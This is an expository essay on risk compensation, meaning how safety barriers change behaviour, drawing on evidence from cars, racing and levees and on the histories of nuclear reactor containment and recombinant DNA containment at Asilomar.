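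An Israeli study, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, also suggests that the response is concentrated in a minority of drivers. The researchers compared a year of national records of cars' safety systems with records of speeding tickets. Cars with the systems got more speeding tickets, but only if they also had parking tickets, which the researchers took as a sign that a driver tends to break rules. The records cannot show whether the systems encouraged speeding or whether people who speed buy better-equipped cars.

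The evidence that cyclists compensate for wearing helmets is weaker still. Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment measured risk-taking in a computer task, not on a bicycle. In *Risk Compensation and Bicycle Helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had Norwegian cyclists ride downhill with and without a helmet. Regular wearers rode more slowly without one, but people who did not normally wear a helmet rode no faster with one. The second group matters more for a helmet law, because these are the people it would newly protect. In *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour*, Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists more reckless.

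Trammell, whose model of safety and speed predicts some compensation whenever fear is holding people back, warns in *Notes on risk compensation* against reading too much into such null results. Drivers would obviously take more care if steering wheels had spikes pointing at their chests, so they must respond to danger at some level. Compensation may also take years to appear after a safety measure, though Sweden's experience suggests that it can come much sooner when the change is obvious. After the country switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims ran 40 percent lower for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Road deaths took about two years to return to their earlier level.

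### Taxis with better brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. The brakes did well on test tracks, and one analysis of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested them on working taxi drivers in Munich. They assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without the brakes, so that careful drivers could not skew the results by choosing safer cars. They recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, and acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

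The taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, but the difference could have been due to chance. Drivers with the brakes went faster, took corners more sharply, held their lane less accurately and more often forced other road users to react suddenly. Because Aschenbrenner and Biehl observed the driving, they had direct evidence that behaviour differed. Similar accident rates alone could also have meant that the brakes did little outside a test track. They listed inattention from feeling safer as one of the ways drivers gave up the brakes' benefit.

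Still, a single fleet may have too few accidents to reveal a 10 percent improvement, so the trial does not establish that the offset was complete. The drivers were also professionals who could earn more by finishing trips sooner. Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis between Oslo and its airport and found a similar response. Vrolix reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. The taxis were not randomly assigned, so the difference may partly reflect who drove them.

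Anti-lock brakes had disappointing results in ordinary cars too. According to the NHTSA, the US road safety agency, an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset their benefit. Some of the disappointing crash record has a mechanical explanation rather than reckless driving. Evans and Gerrish compared two-car crashes in five states and found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly is a hazard to an ordinary car following it, however careful the driver in front is. On dry roads, cars with anti-lock brakes ran into moving cars ahead 23 percent more often, with a margin of error of 15 points, which Evans and Gerrish took as a sign that their drivers were following more closely or driving faster.

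### Racing teams

Stock-car racing avoids many of the complications of road data. Sobel, an economist who studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, told Insurance Journal (2007) that he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving (quoted in Building Speed), though injuries still fell.

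If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, these figures imply that drivers offset a modest part of the safety gain. Suppose a safer car cuts the chance of injury in each accident by 10 percent and accidents increase by 2 percent. Injuries then fall by 8.2 percent (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918) instead of 10 percent, so drivers have given up about a fifth of the gain. Andrew Maness studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8 percent, according to a summary on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). By the same calculation, drivers would give up about a third of the gain. He attributed a 3.6 percent increase in wrecked vehicles to the combination of a head and neck restraint, softer track walls and a redesigned car.

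The extra accidents may harm people other than the driver. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used race-level data to examine a major NASCAR safety rule and found that it led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. The danger to bystanders may be the more relevant result for a hazardous technology, because a driver can benefit from a trade-off that leaves them worse off.

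The largest offset measured in racing was in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance of dying in an accident than to safety changes in general.

Trammell expects larger offsets in racing than on the road because a little extra speed can win, drivers know their equipment well, and no speed limit holds them back. Where fear of injury restrains them, a safer car lets them attempt passes they would otherwise decline. According to Econlib, after one team's drivers were wrecked at high-speed tracks three times in a season, the team's president blamed a false sense of security after five years without a death in NASCAR's top three series.

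The comparison with road driving is rough because researchers have not measured racing drivers and motorists on a common scale. The NASCAR offsets are also smaller than the complete offset Peltzman reported for ordinary drivers. Racing gives clearer evidence that compensation happens, and reasonable grounds to expect more of it, but it does not show that a complete offset is normal, even where a small gain in speed is very valuable.

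### When to expect compensation

Hedlund proposed four conditions that help explain why the findings vary so much. People have to notice a safety measure, and it has to affect them, either by changing how the task feels or by making them feel safer. They also need a motive to change their behaviour and the freedom to do so. If any condition is missing, he expects little or no compensation.

| Protection | Noticed? | Effect on the user | Motive to go faster | Freedom to do so | Offset found |
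|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts on the road | At first, then habit | Slight | A few minutes saved | Limited by traffic and police | Disputed, often none |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes, in hard braking | Shorter, steadier stops | More fares | Limited by traffic and police | Close to complete in Munich |
| Safer cars in NASCAR | Yes | Less fear of injury | Prizes | Wide, within race rules | About a fifth to a third |

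Taxi drivers appear to have compensated more than racing drivers, although they had less to gain, possibly because brakes help a driver avoid a crash, while a stronger car or a belt mainly reduces injury in one. A driver can also notice improved brakes immediately, but learns how well a belt works only in a crash. Several researchers cited by Vrolix, including Sagberg, concluded that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that reduce the harm accidents cause.

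The airbag evidence only partly fits this rule. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that injury claims for car models that gained airbags rose relative to claims for other models, and argued that owners of the cars with airbags drove more aggressively. When they analyzed the years separately, the effect appeared in only two of the four comparisons. Many other studies found significantly fewer driver deaths in cars with airbags.

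### Building behind levees

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river off the surrounding land. It keeps danger out, while a reactor building keeps danger in, but in both cases people must decide how much to place where a failure would do harm. Levees are therefore the closest measured case of the relationship between containment and growth.

The American geographer Gilbert White made the classic argument in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), where he called floods acts of God but flood losses "largely acts of man". A levee stops the small, frequent floods that used to keep builders away, so the land becomes more attractive and fills with homes and factories. When a flood rises above the levee, it destroys property that would not otherwise have been there. Later researchers called this process the levee effect. White objected to relying on levees alone, and wanted governments to also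 consider limits on building, flood-resistant construction, warnings and insurance.

As in the earlier example of the 100 plants, growth cancels the protection only when it matches the improvement in the barrier. If a levee reduces flooding from one year in 10 to one year in 100, the property at risk would have to grow tenfold to cancel the protection, and each flood that got through would then cost ten times as much.

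American law permits less caution behind levees, which makes the danger easy to overlook. If a levee meets the federal standard, meaning it can hold a flood with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, owners behind it do not have to buy the flood insurance that lenders require on unprotected floodplains. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one larger flood is about 26 percent.

It is harder to show that levees cause the growth. Governments build them to protect existing towns or towns they expect to grow, so protected areas would probably have more people than unprotected ones anyway. A useful comparison has to track both kinds of land over time, and the two should have had similar prospects before the levees were built.

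*The Interplay Between Structural Flood Protection, Population Density, and Flood Mortality Along the Jamuna River, Bangladesh* (Ferdous et al., 2020) studies a floodplain where a levee has protected only one bank of the river since the 1960s, with the level of protection varying along its length. Population density grew most where protection was highest. Comparing growth within one floodplain, rather than population size alone, reduces the influence of permanent differences between areas. However, the authorities did not choose the bank at random, so better prospects on the protected side could still explain part of the result. Death rates in the 2017 floods were lower in the less protected areas, as one would expect if people there had stayed better prepared, but a single flood season is weak evidence.

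Mård, Di Baldassarre and Mazzoleni (2018), in *Nighttime Light Data Reveal How Flood Protection Shapes Human Proximity to Rivers*, used satellite images of night-time lights to track where people lived before and after damaging floods. Societies with little protection tended to move away from the river afterwards, while those with strong protection stayed close to it. Here too, comparing the same places over time removes some of the fixed differences between them. But strongly protected societies are usually richer, and may stay because they can afford to rebuild. Both studies support White's account of where people settle, but neither cleanly separates the effect of the levee from that of the wealth and expectations that led people to build it.

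### From drivers and towns to organisations

None of these percentages applies to a company or agency that builds dangerous technology. A driver makes many small choices a day and feels the result of each, while an organisation may decide only once in several years whether to build a larger plant, and may never see its barrier tested. Unlike a driver adjusting by habit, an organisation also has engineers and inspectors who can notice that it is taking more risk because it trusts the barrier, and can object before the decision takes effect.

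Hedlund's conditions apply to organisations better than the numbers do, because they describe circumstances rather than car drivers. An organisation that pays for a barrier certainly notices it. Its motive to compensate depends on what it would gain by moving faster, so a laboratory racing a competitor resembles a racing team, and a utility selling electricity at a fixed price is closer to a commuter. Its freedom to compensate depends on the regulator. A licence that caps output removes one way to do so, unless the regulator raises the cap because of the barrier. Containment, like a seat belt, reduces the harm from accidents rather than preventing them. Drivers seem to respond weakly to that kind of protection because they rarely think about it. This is less reassuring for containment, because an organisation can write the barrier into its plans and its licence application.

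The studies also differ in who is hurt. A driver who compensates too much may die, and this fear limits the response. An organisation whose barrier fails may harm mostly other people, as in the pit crews' case, so it has less reason to be cautious than the drivers had. Towns behind levees also resemble organisations in how costs are shared, since the council that approves the houses gains the tax revenue while the national government often pays for the levee and the recovery. The levee studies are therefore a better guide than the seat-belt studies to how confidence might affect the scale of an industry, even though researchers cannot assign levees at random as they did the brakes in Munich.

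## Containment as the condition for building: nuclear power reactors

Containment buildings let American utilities put reactors closer to towns. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, openly cited containment as a reason for accepting such sites. In 1966 the AEC's own advisers warned that containment might fail in the worst accidents, but utilities kept ordering new reactors.

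### Distance as the first protection

Early government reactors had no containment buildings. By 1948 a group of experts called the Reactor Safeguard Committee had a rule of thumb for how much land to keep clear around each one, according to Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*:

**exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)**

The committee assumed that half of the reactor's fission products would escape in a cloud. It allowed for weather and evacuation time, and accepted that someone at the edge of the zone would still receive 300 roentgens, an extremely severe radiation dose.

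A reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat needed controlled land within a radius of one mile. A reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, would have needed a radius of about 17 miles. The area grows in proportion to power, from about 3 square miles for the small reactor to about 940 for the large one. Few utilities could have controlled that much land near their customers, where they wanted to build because transmission lines were expensive.

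### How a building replaced the distance

In the early 1950s, General Electric's engineers enclosed a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell. The site was only 25 to 30 miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Almost all American power reactors designed after that had some form of containment. In 1956 the AEC's general manager told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that containment would probably replace or supplement isolation.

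Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked whether it might be wiser to keep reactors away from people. Commissioner Willard Libby replied that no reactor was absolutely safe, but that the AEC could accept one near a densely populated area if its containment would keep in any significant amount of radioactive material. Libby's reply is clearer evidence of a permission effect than Seaborg's 1965 letter to Congress, because he was describing how the AEC made its decisions. Soon afterwards the AEC issued construction permits for three reactors near large population centres. One of them, Indian Point, had a double containment because it was only 24 miles from New York City.

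The AEC sometimes gave permission to build before it was satisfied with the estimated radiation doses from an accident. In 1958 it reviewed a small reactor for Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant calculated that after a core melt, a person who stayed at the edge of the exclusion zone for eight hours could receive 4,800 rems to the thyroid. Clifford Beck, who ran the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said that year that anything over 200 rems would concern him. The advisory committee and the regulatory staff thought 4,800 was much too high, but hoped that design changes and further research would lower the figure. They recommended approval on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and the owner acquired more land. The committee admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice on distance.

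In 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed minimum distances for all reactors, including 10 to 20 miles between a large reactor and a large city. Companies objected that fixed numbers would be hard to change and would soon be out of date, and the AEC withdrew the proposal. Its 1962 siting criteria instead based the distances on the radiation doses expected from an assumed accident. They also let applicants make up for a shorter distance with engineered safeguards, such as sprays, filters and emergency cooling.

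### Ravenswood and the limit of permission

Consolidated Edison soon tested how far safeguards could replace distance. In December 1962 it applied to build a 1,000-megawatt plant at Ravenswood in Queens, a mile and a half from Central Park, according to *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992). For a reactor of this power, the AEC's sample calculation gave an exclusion radius of one mile. People could live beyond that, but the nearest town of more than about 25,000 was supposed to be at least 21.5 miles away. The utility's exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people lived or worked within five miles. The utility wanted the site mainly to limit the cost of transmission lines, many of which it had to bury in the city at about $3 million a mile.

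Consolidated Edison proposed a stronger barrier instead of distance from populated areas. A concrete dome five and a half feet thick would surround two steel shells set two feet apart. Pumps would keep the gap between the shells below atmospheric pressure and return any leakage to the inner shell. The company said this design would contain even a complete core melt. Its chairman, Harland Forbes, argued that a plant was either safe or not, regardless of whether an accident would affect 500 people or five million.

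The AEC's regulatory staff disagreed. A computer study suggested that the plant would exceed the radiation limits even if all its safeguards worked as planned. The staff also thought the number of people nearby mattered, because thousands of people are much easier to evacuate than millions, and a small release that would disperse harmlessly in the countryside could endanger a city.

Consolidated Edison withdrew the application in January 1964, saying it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the advisory committee noticed that this power would need the long transmission lines the company had wanted to avoid. Local residents had also campaigned against the plant, but Walker thinks the regulators' doubts played a major and perhaps decisive part.

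In 1965 the staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission asked the commissioners to rule out reactors in large cities until the industry had more experience with the new safeguards, which the staff thought would take about ten years. The commissioners refused, largely because they feared that a ban would discourage nuclear power. The staff then adopted an unwritten limit and opposed any large reactor with more people around it than Indian Point had.

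This limit changed where companies built but did not stop them from building. Boston Edison gave up a site nine miles from the centre of Boston and chose one near Plymouth, Massachusetts. A New Jersey utility gave up a site 17 miles from Philadelphia and planned two slightly larger reactors in a sparsely populated township.

### The ordering boom

Utilities ordered reactors much faster from 1966. Walker's figures also show how much of all new generating capacity was nuclear.

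| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 or 7 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) gives a figure of four for 1965, but Walker's earlier book gives seven and lists them by manufacturer, so seven is probably right.

The reactors also became much larger. A utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey in 1963, and it began operating in 1969. In those six years the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Manufacturers designed these plants when operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. They had scaled up coal plants in the same way since the early 1950s, with apparent success. But by the late 1960s the largest coal plants were proving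 less reliable than their owners had expected, and even the strongly pro-nuclear Joint Committee worried about the jump in reactor size.

From 1965 to 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as many cases. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The staff evidently still reviewed applications closely, although some of the delay came from having too few people.

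### What caused the boom

Low prices did much more than confidence in containment to start the boom. General Electric offered to build Oyster Creek for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse copied the offer. The two companies sold twelve more plants on similar terms in three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The utility that bought Oyster Creek published a comparison in which nuclear power was cheaper than coal, and other utilities noticed.

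Utilities were also pooling their power, so a company could build a very large plant and sell the surplus to its neighbours. Larger plants were expected to produce cheaper electricity, which especially helped nuclear power because reactors were expensive to build. Public concern about air pollution made coal less attractive. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility in a coal-producing region, chose two 1,065-megawatt reactors, which persuaded many analysts that nuclear power had become competitive.

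The timing also suggests that containment did not trigger the boom. It had been standard on American power reactors for about a decade, but orders remained few until manufacturers cut their prices. Containment helped by removing an obstacle, since few utilities could have bought a large reactor at any price if they had been required to clear 940 square miles around it.

The nuclear industry did not trust containment completely. In 1957 General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago unless the government helped insure reactors against a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, and Congress added $500 million. Without that support, manufacturers might have left the business despite their confidence in containment.

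### When one failure could defeat every barrier

Until the mid-1960s, the AEC's experts expected the containment building to withstand any accident inside it. They thought radioactive material could escape only through an unrelated mishap, such as a door left open.

The first serious doubt concerned the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the reactor core. In November 1965 the advisory committee warned that a vessel might burst and throw fragments through the containment, though it thought this very unlikely. Industry representatives complained that the committee was inventing problems. The AEC nevertheless introduced stricter guidelines for making and inspecting vessels. By 1968 the committee saw substantial progress in that area, but less in designing plants that could survive a burst vessel.

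The committee found a more serious problem in the summer of 1966, while reviewing new reactors for Dresden and Indian Point. The containment buildings might not hold a molten core. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace the water quickly or the fuel will melt. Experts had expected a containment building to hold the molten core of a small reactor, but a larger core gave off more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion.

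The molten fuel might melt through the pressure vessel and then through the building's concrete floor. Engineers called this the China syndrome, joking that the fuel would keep going until it reached China. The molten fuel might also cause an explosion by turning water to steam or releasing gases that reacted with each other.

The barriers were not independent, because a failure of emergency cooling could destroy both the reactor vessel and the containment. If designers had assumed the containment would hold in 99 of every 100 core melts, but every melt breached it, large releases would be a hundred times as likely as they had calculated.

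### From containing a meltdown to preventing one

By August 1966 the advisory committee had drafted a letter asking the AEC to find ways for a reactor to survive a core melt even without emergency cooling, and to make the emergency cooling more reliable. The committee wanted substantial progress within two years. The commissioners asked it not to send the letter. They worried that the public would misunderstand it, and Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that it would harm the industry. He offered to set up a task force instead. The committee agreed, although some members objected that they had approved the Dresden and Indian Point reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out.

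Both manufacturers improved their emergency cooling. Westinghouse also proposed a water-cooled steel tank under the Indian Point reactor to catch molten fuel, but it did not regard the tank as a proven safeguard.

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chaired the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned that this membership might make the report too optimistic. A minority considered publishing a dissent but decided against it after the others agreed to revisions.

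The Ergen report appeared in October 1967, about ten months late. It was the first official public admission that containment might fail after a loss of coolant. It said that a breach could follow within hours or days if emergency cooling failed, but that existing cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent this. It recommended more research on cooling and only a small effort on ways to survive a meltdown. The AEC's staff thought the report was too optimistic, because existing tests did not adequately cover emergency cooling. The AEC published the report with a brief press release that gave no hint of its findings.

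Regulators also loosened their requirements for containment, the last barrier, while requiring more of the systems meant to protect it. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the AEC's 1965 draft design criteria required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" for such a failure, but it called for more backup equipment for electrical power and cooling.

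General Electric wanted to go further and relax containment requirements in return for better emergency cooling. One of its vice presidents wrote to Seaborg that improved accident prevention might allow "compensating adjustments" in the equipment that limited an accident's consequences. The company was attempting risk compensation by trading a gain in one safeguard for savings on another. The AEC refused, and Beck told the company that it did not recognise the value of independent lines of defence.

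### Why the warning did not stop orders

Few people outside the industry and the AEC knew about the problem at first. The advisory committee raised it privately in mid-1966. The AEC published the Ergen report with little publicity near the end of the busiest year for orders. Many utilities may have ordered reactors without knowing that the experts had lost confidence in the containment building.

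The utilities' later orders give little sign that the report changed their minds. Reactor orders fell from 31 in 1967 to 17 in 1968, but nuclear power's share of new capacity fell only from 49 to 47 percent. Utilities were therefore buying fewer power plants of every kind, but they chose nuclear power almost as often as before.

The manufacturers knew about the problem. They kept selling reactors while they spent money on better cooling and complained about the cost and delay. They could add pumps and water supplies to existing designs, but nobody had a proven way to contain a large molten core. Waiting for one would have disrupted projects that manufacturers and utilities had already committed to.

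The AEC had similar reasons to go ahead. Congress had told it both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public, and its commissioners feared that long delays would end the boom. Even the advisory committee thought that a core melt combined with a failure of emergency cooling was very unlikely, and it supported both of the reactors that had prompted its warning. The staff also kept large reactors out of the most crowded areas, so distance still gave the public some protection.

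Confidence in emergency cooling therefore rested partly on technical judgement and partly on convenience, though the record does not show how much each contributed. The AEC accepted the cooling systems before testing them under realistic conditions.

### The cooling tests

The AEC planned to settle the question with a test reactor in Idaho called the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). In 1965 the project was already behind schedule. The AEC then expected to run the main test in April 1969, but workers were still building the reactor that year. Weak management and a design change caused some of the delay, and the AEC also moved money from LOFT to a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used.

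In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests to help design LOFT. They used an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for the core of a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

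Nobody had expected this result, so it showed that the AEC could not rely on its methods for predicting what the water would do. It did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a power plant, because the model differed from a real reactor in size, shape and the paths the water could take.

The AEC first tried to keep the results quiet. Utilities were pressing for faster licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the new type of reactor. In June 1971, doubts about cooling led the AEC to introduce interim rules that effectively limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The rules slowed the industry slightly by forcing some plants to run at lower power.

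The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules vague and wanted much stronger action. Some scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared the Union's technical doubts, though not its alarm. The AEC agreed to hold public hearings, which began in January 1972. Opponents at the hearings accused the agency of silencing staff who disagreed with it. Even members of the Joint Committee, long its allies, talked of breaking up the AEC.

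### The turn to probabilities

As long as experts believed that containment would hold in any accident, the AEC could say that even the worst accident would not harm the public. After 1966 it had to argue that an accident that harmed the public was possible but extremely unlikely. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later described this as a change in the basis of reactor safety from certainty to probability.

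The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had little basis for estimating the probability of a severe accident. WASH-740, a 1957 study for Congress, found that a severe accident with no working containment could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts guessed that the chance was about one in a million per reactor each year, but the AEC admitted that nobody knew. An update in the mid-1960s found that the consequences could be even worse because reactors had become larger.

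A contractor working on the update concluded from very limited data that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect two major accidents a year. Another method put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor each year. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

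Some low estimates came from assuming that backup systems would fail independently. General Electric calculated that the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed were less than one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff estimated about one in 1,000. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

In March 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce better estimates. Nearly 60 people worked on his study, WASH-1400. They used fault trees, diagrams that start with an accident and trace it back through the combinations of equipment failures that could cause it. If analysts know how often each part fails, they can estimate how often the accident will happen. The estimate can account for a shared cause of failure, such as the loss of a power supply that serves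 two pumps, only if the analysts think to include it.

The AEC had political as well as technical reasons for the study. Critics often quoted WASH-740, and AEC officials wanted a more reassuring answer. Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who met with Rasmussen, wondered whether they should attempt the study before they really knew how to do it.

WASH-1400 came out in 1975. Critics attacked its data, calculations and comparisons with other risks so strongly that the NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, partly rejected it in 1979. Its reputation recovered after Three Mile Island, because it had identified weaknesses that contributed to that accident. Its method was useful for finding weak points even though its overall probabilities were unreliable. Checking odds as low as the AEC wanted would have taken generations of reactor operation.

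### Containment inside the fuel

Developers of some new reactors are again asking regulators to accept a different barrier. Their fuel consists of uranium grains about the size of poppy seeds, each coated with layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in fission products at very high temperatures. The NRC uses the term "functional containment" for one or more barriers that together limit a release, with or without a conventional containment building. It accepted this approach in principle in 2018. In December 2023 it issued a construction permit for Hermes, a coated-fuel test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

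These barriers may also reduce the distance that regulators require. Large American reactors have an emergency planning zone with a radius of about ten miles, where authorities prepare to evacuate or shelter residents. Under a rule the NRC adopted in 2023, developers of small reactors can base the zone's size on the radiation doses they calculate for possible accidents. For some designs, the zone may extend no further than the edge of the site.

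Supporters argue that a small reactor with heat-resistant fuel does not need the same containment building as a large one cooled by high-pressure water. The small reactor contains less radioactive material, and if its coolant is at low pressure, there is no burst of steam to contain. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, want a physical containment building as well as the coated fuel, in case the designers have missed something. A manufacturing fault could also affect many fuel grains at once, just as one defect in West Germany disabled all the shutdown relays. The coatings on the grains do, however, work without pumps or electricity, unlike the emergency cooling of the 1960s.

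As in the 1960s, demand for electricity is driving the expansion of nuclear power, and confidence in the new barriers makes it easier to approve. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He also told the Department of Energy to speed up test reactors that it can authorise itself, without an NRC licence, and the department chose 11 projects that August. Supporters say that slow reviews add cost without making reactors safer, while critics fear that deadlines will push reviewers to accept new barriers before there is enough evidence that they work.

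Kairos's Hermes reactor is a more cautious step than the large reactors of the 1960s. It will produce only 35 megawatts of heat, and Kairos plans to learn from it before building larger plants. Under the 1948 formula, a reactor of that size with no containment would have needed an exclusion radius of about 1.9 miles.

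## Containment as the condition for research: recombinant DNA and dangerous pathogens

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. They soon stopped some of this work because they could not tell how dangerous it was, and resumed it seven months later after agreeing on how to contain it. Regulators accepted the work because of the containment, as with reactors near cities. Biologists then spent several years testing the containment and loosening the rules.

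### A pause with two ways out

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA. His student Janet Mertz would then put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

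A newly discovered enzyme soon made joining DNA much easier, and other biologists began to worry. In July 1974 a committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

According to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the committee wanted the pause to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Good containment could therefore end the pause even if nobody had learned how dangerous the experiments were. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that laboratories everywhere observed the pause.

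### How the pause ended

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They had little data and disagreed sharply. One working group proposed a detailed system of restrictions. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted to keep animal virus DNA out of bacteria until safer strains existed.

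On the second afternoon the biologist Sydney Brenner led a session on biological containment, which meant designing bacteria and viruses that could not survive if they escaped. Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it wrote and revised the rules, recalls that Brenner's enthusiasm led people to look for other ways to reopen the blocked research. One group stayed up that night and had drafted a design for a safer virus by morning.

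The next evening several lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government might write the rules if they did not. The warnings strengthened the scientists' wish to agree. On the last morning Brenner asked for a vote on the statement "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and an overwhelming majority supported it. Just before lunch, only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the full provisional statement.

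This is an almost pure permission effect, since the sentence that ended the pause also made containment the condition for resuming research. The people giving permission also wanted to do the experiments. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that the participants had a stake in the science moving forward and in not leaving the rules to others.

The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), set out two principles: scientists should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement described four levels of containment.

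| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Bacteria and carrier DNA | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Ordinary | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets | Existing ones at first, safer ones when available | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals |
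| Moderate | Gloves, cabinets for all transfers, air pressure below that outside | Clearly impaired outside the laboratory | DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested and unable to grow outside | Making some dangerous human pathogens resistant to drugs |

Berg and colleagues ruled out three kinds of experiment at every level of containment: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They admitted that early estimates of risk would be intuitive, and asked for standards that were stricter at the beginning and that scientists could change as they learned more.

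### The disabled bacterium

Most laboratories worked with a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, first grown from a patient's sample in the 1920s. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that many scientists believed K-12 had lost the ability to live outside the laboratory. Microbiologists still worried that an escaped K-12 cell might pass its new genes to the hardier *E. coli* in someone's gut.

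Biological containment was meant to block both routes. The host bacterium would need conditions found only in the laboratory, and the carrier DNA, usually a small ring called a plasmid, would be unable to move into other bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama who had argued for tighter restrictions than Berg's committee did, led the work on the best-known disabled strain. It could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the gut, and bile killed it.

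NIH's standard for a disabled system was that no more than one cell in 100 million should be able to maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if someone poured a litre down a drain, about 10,000 might still be able to maintain it. This is one reason the limit on volume mattered, and why the disabled bacterium was used in addition to the first barrier, not in place of it.

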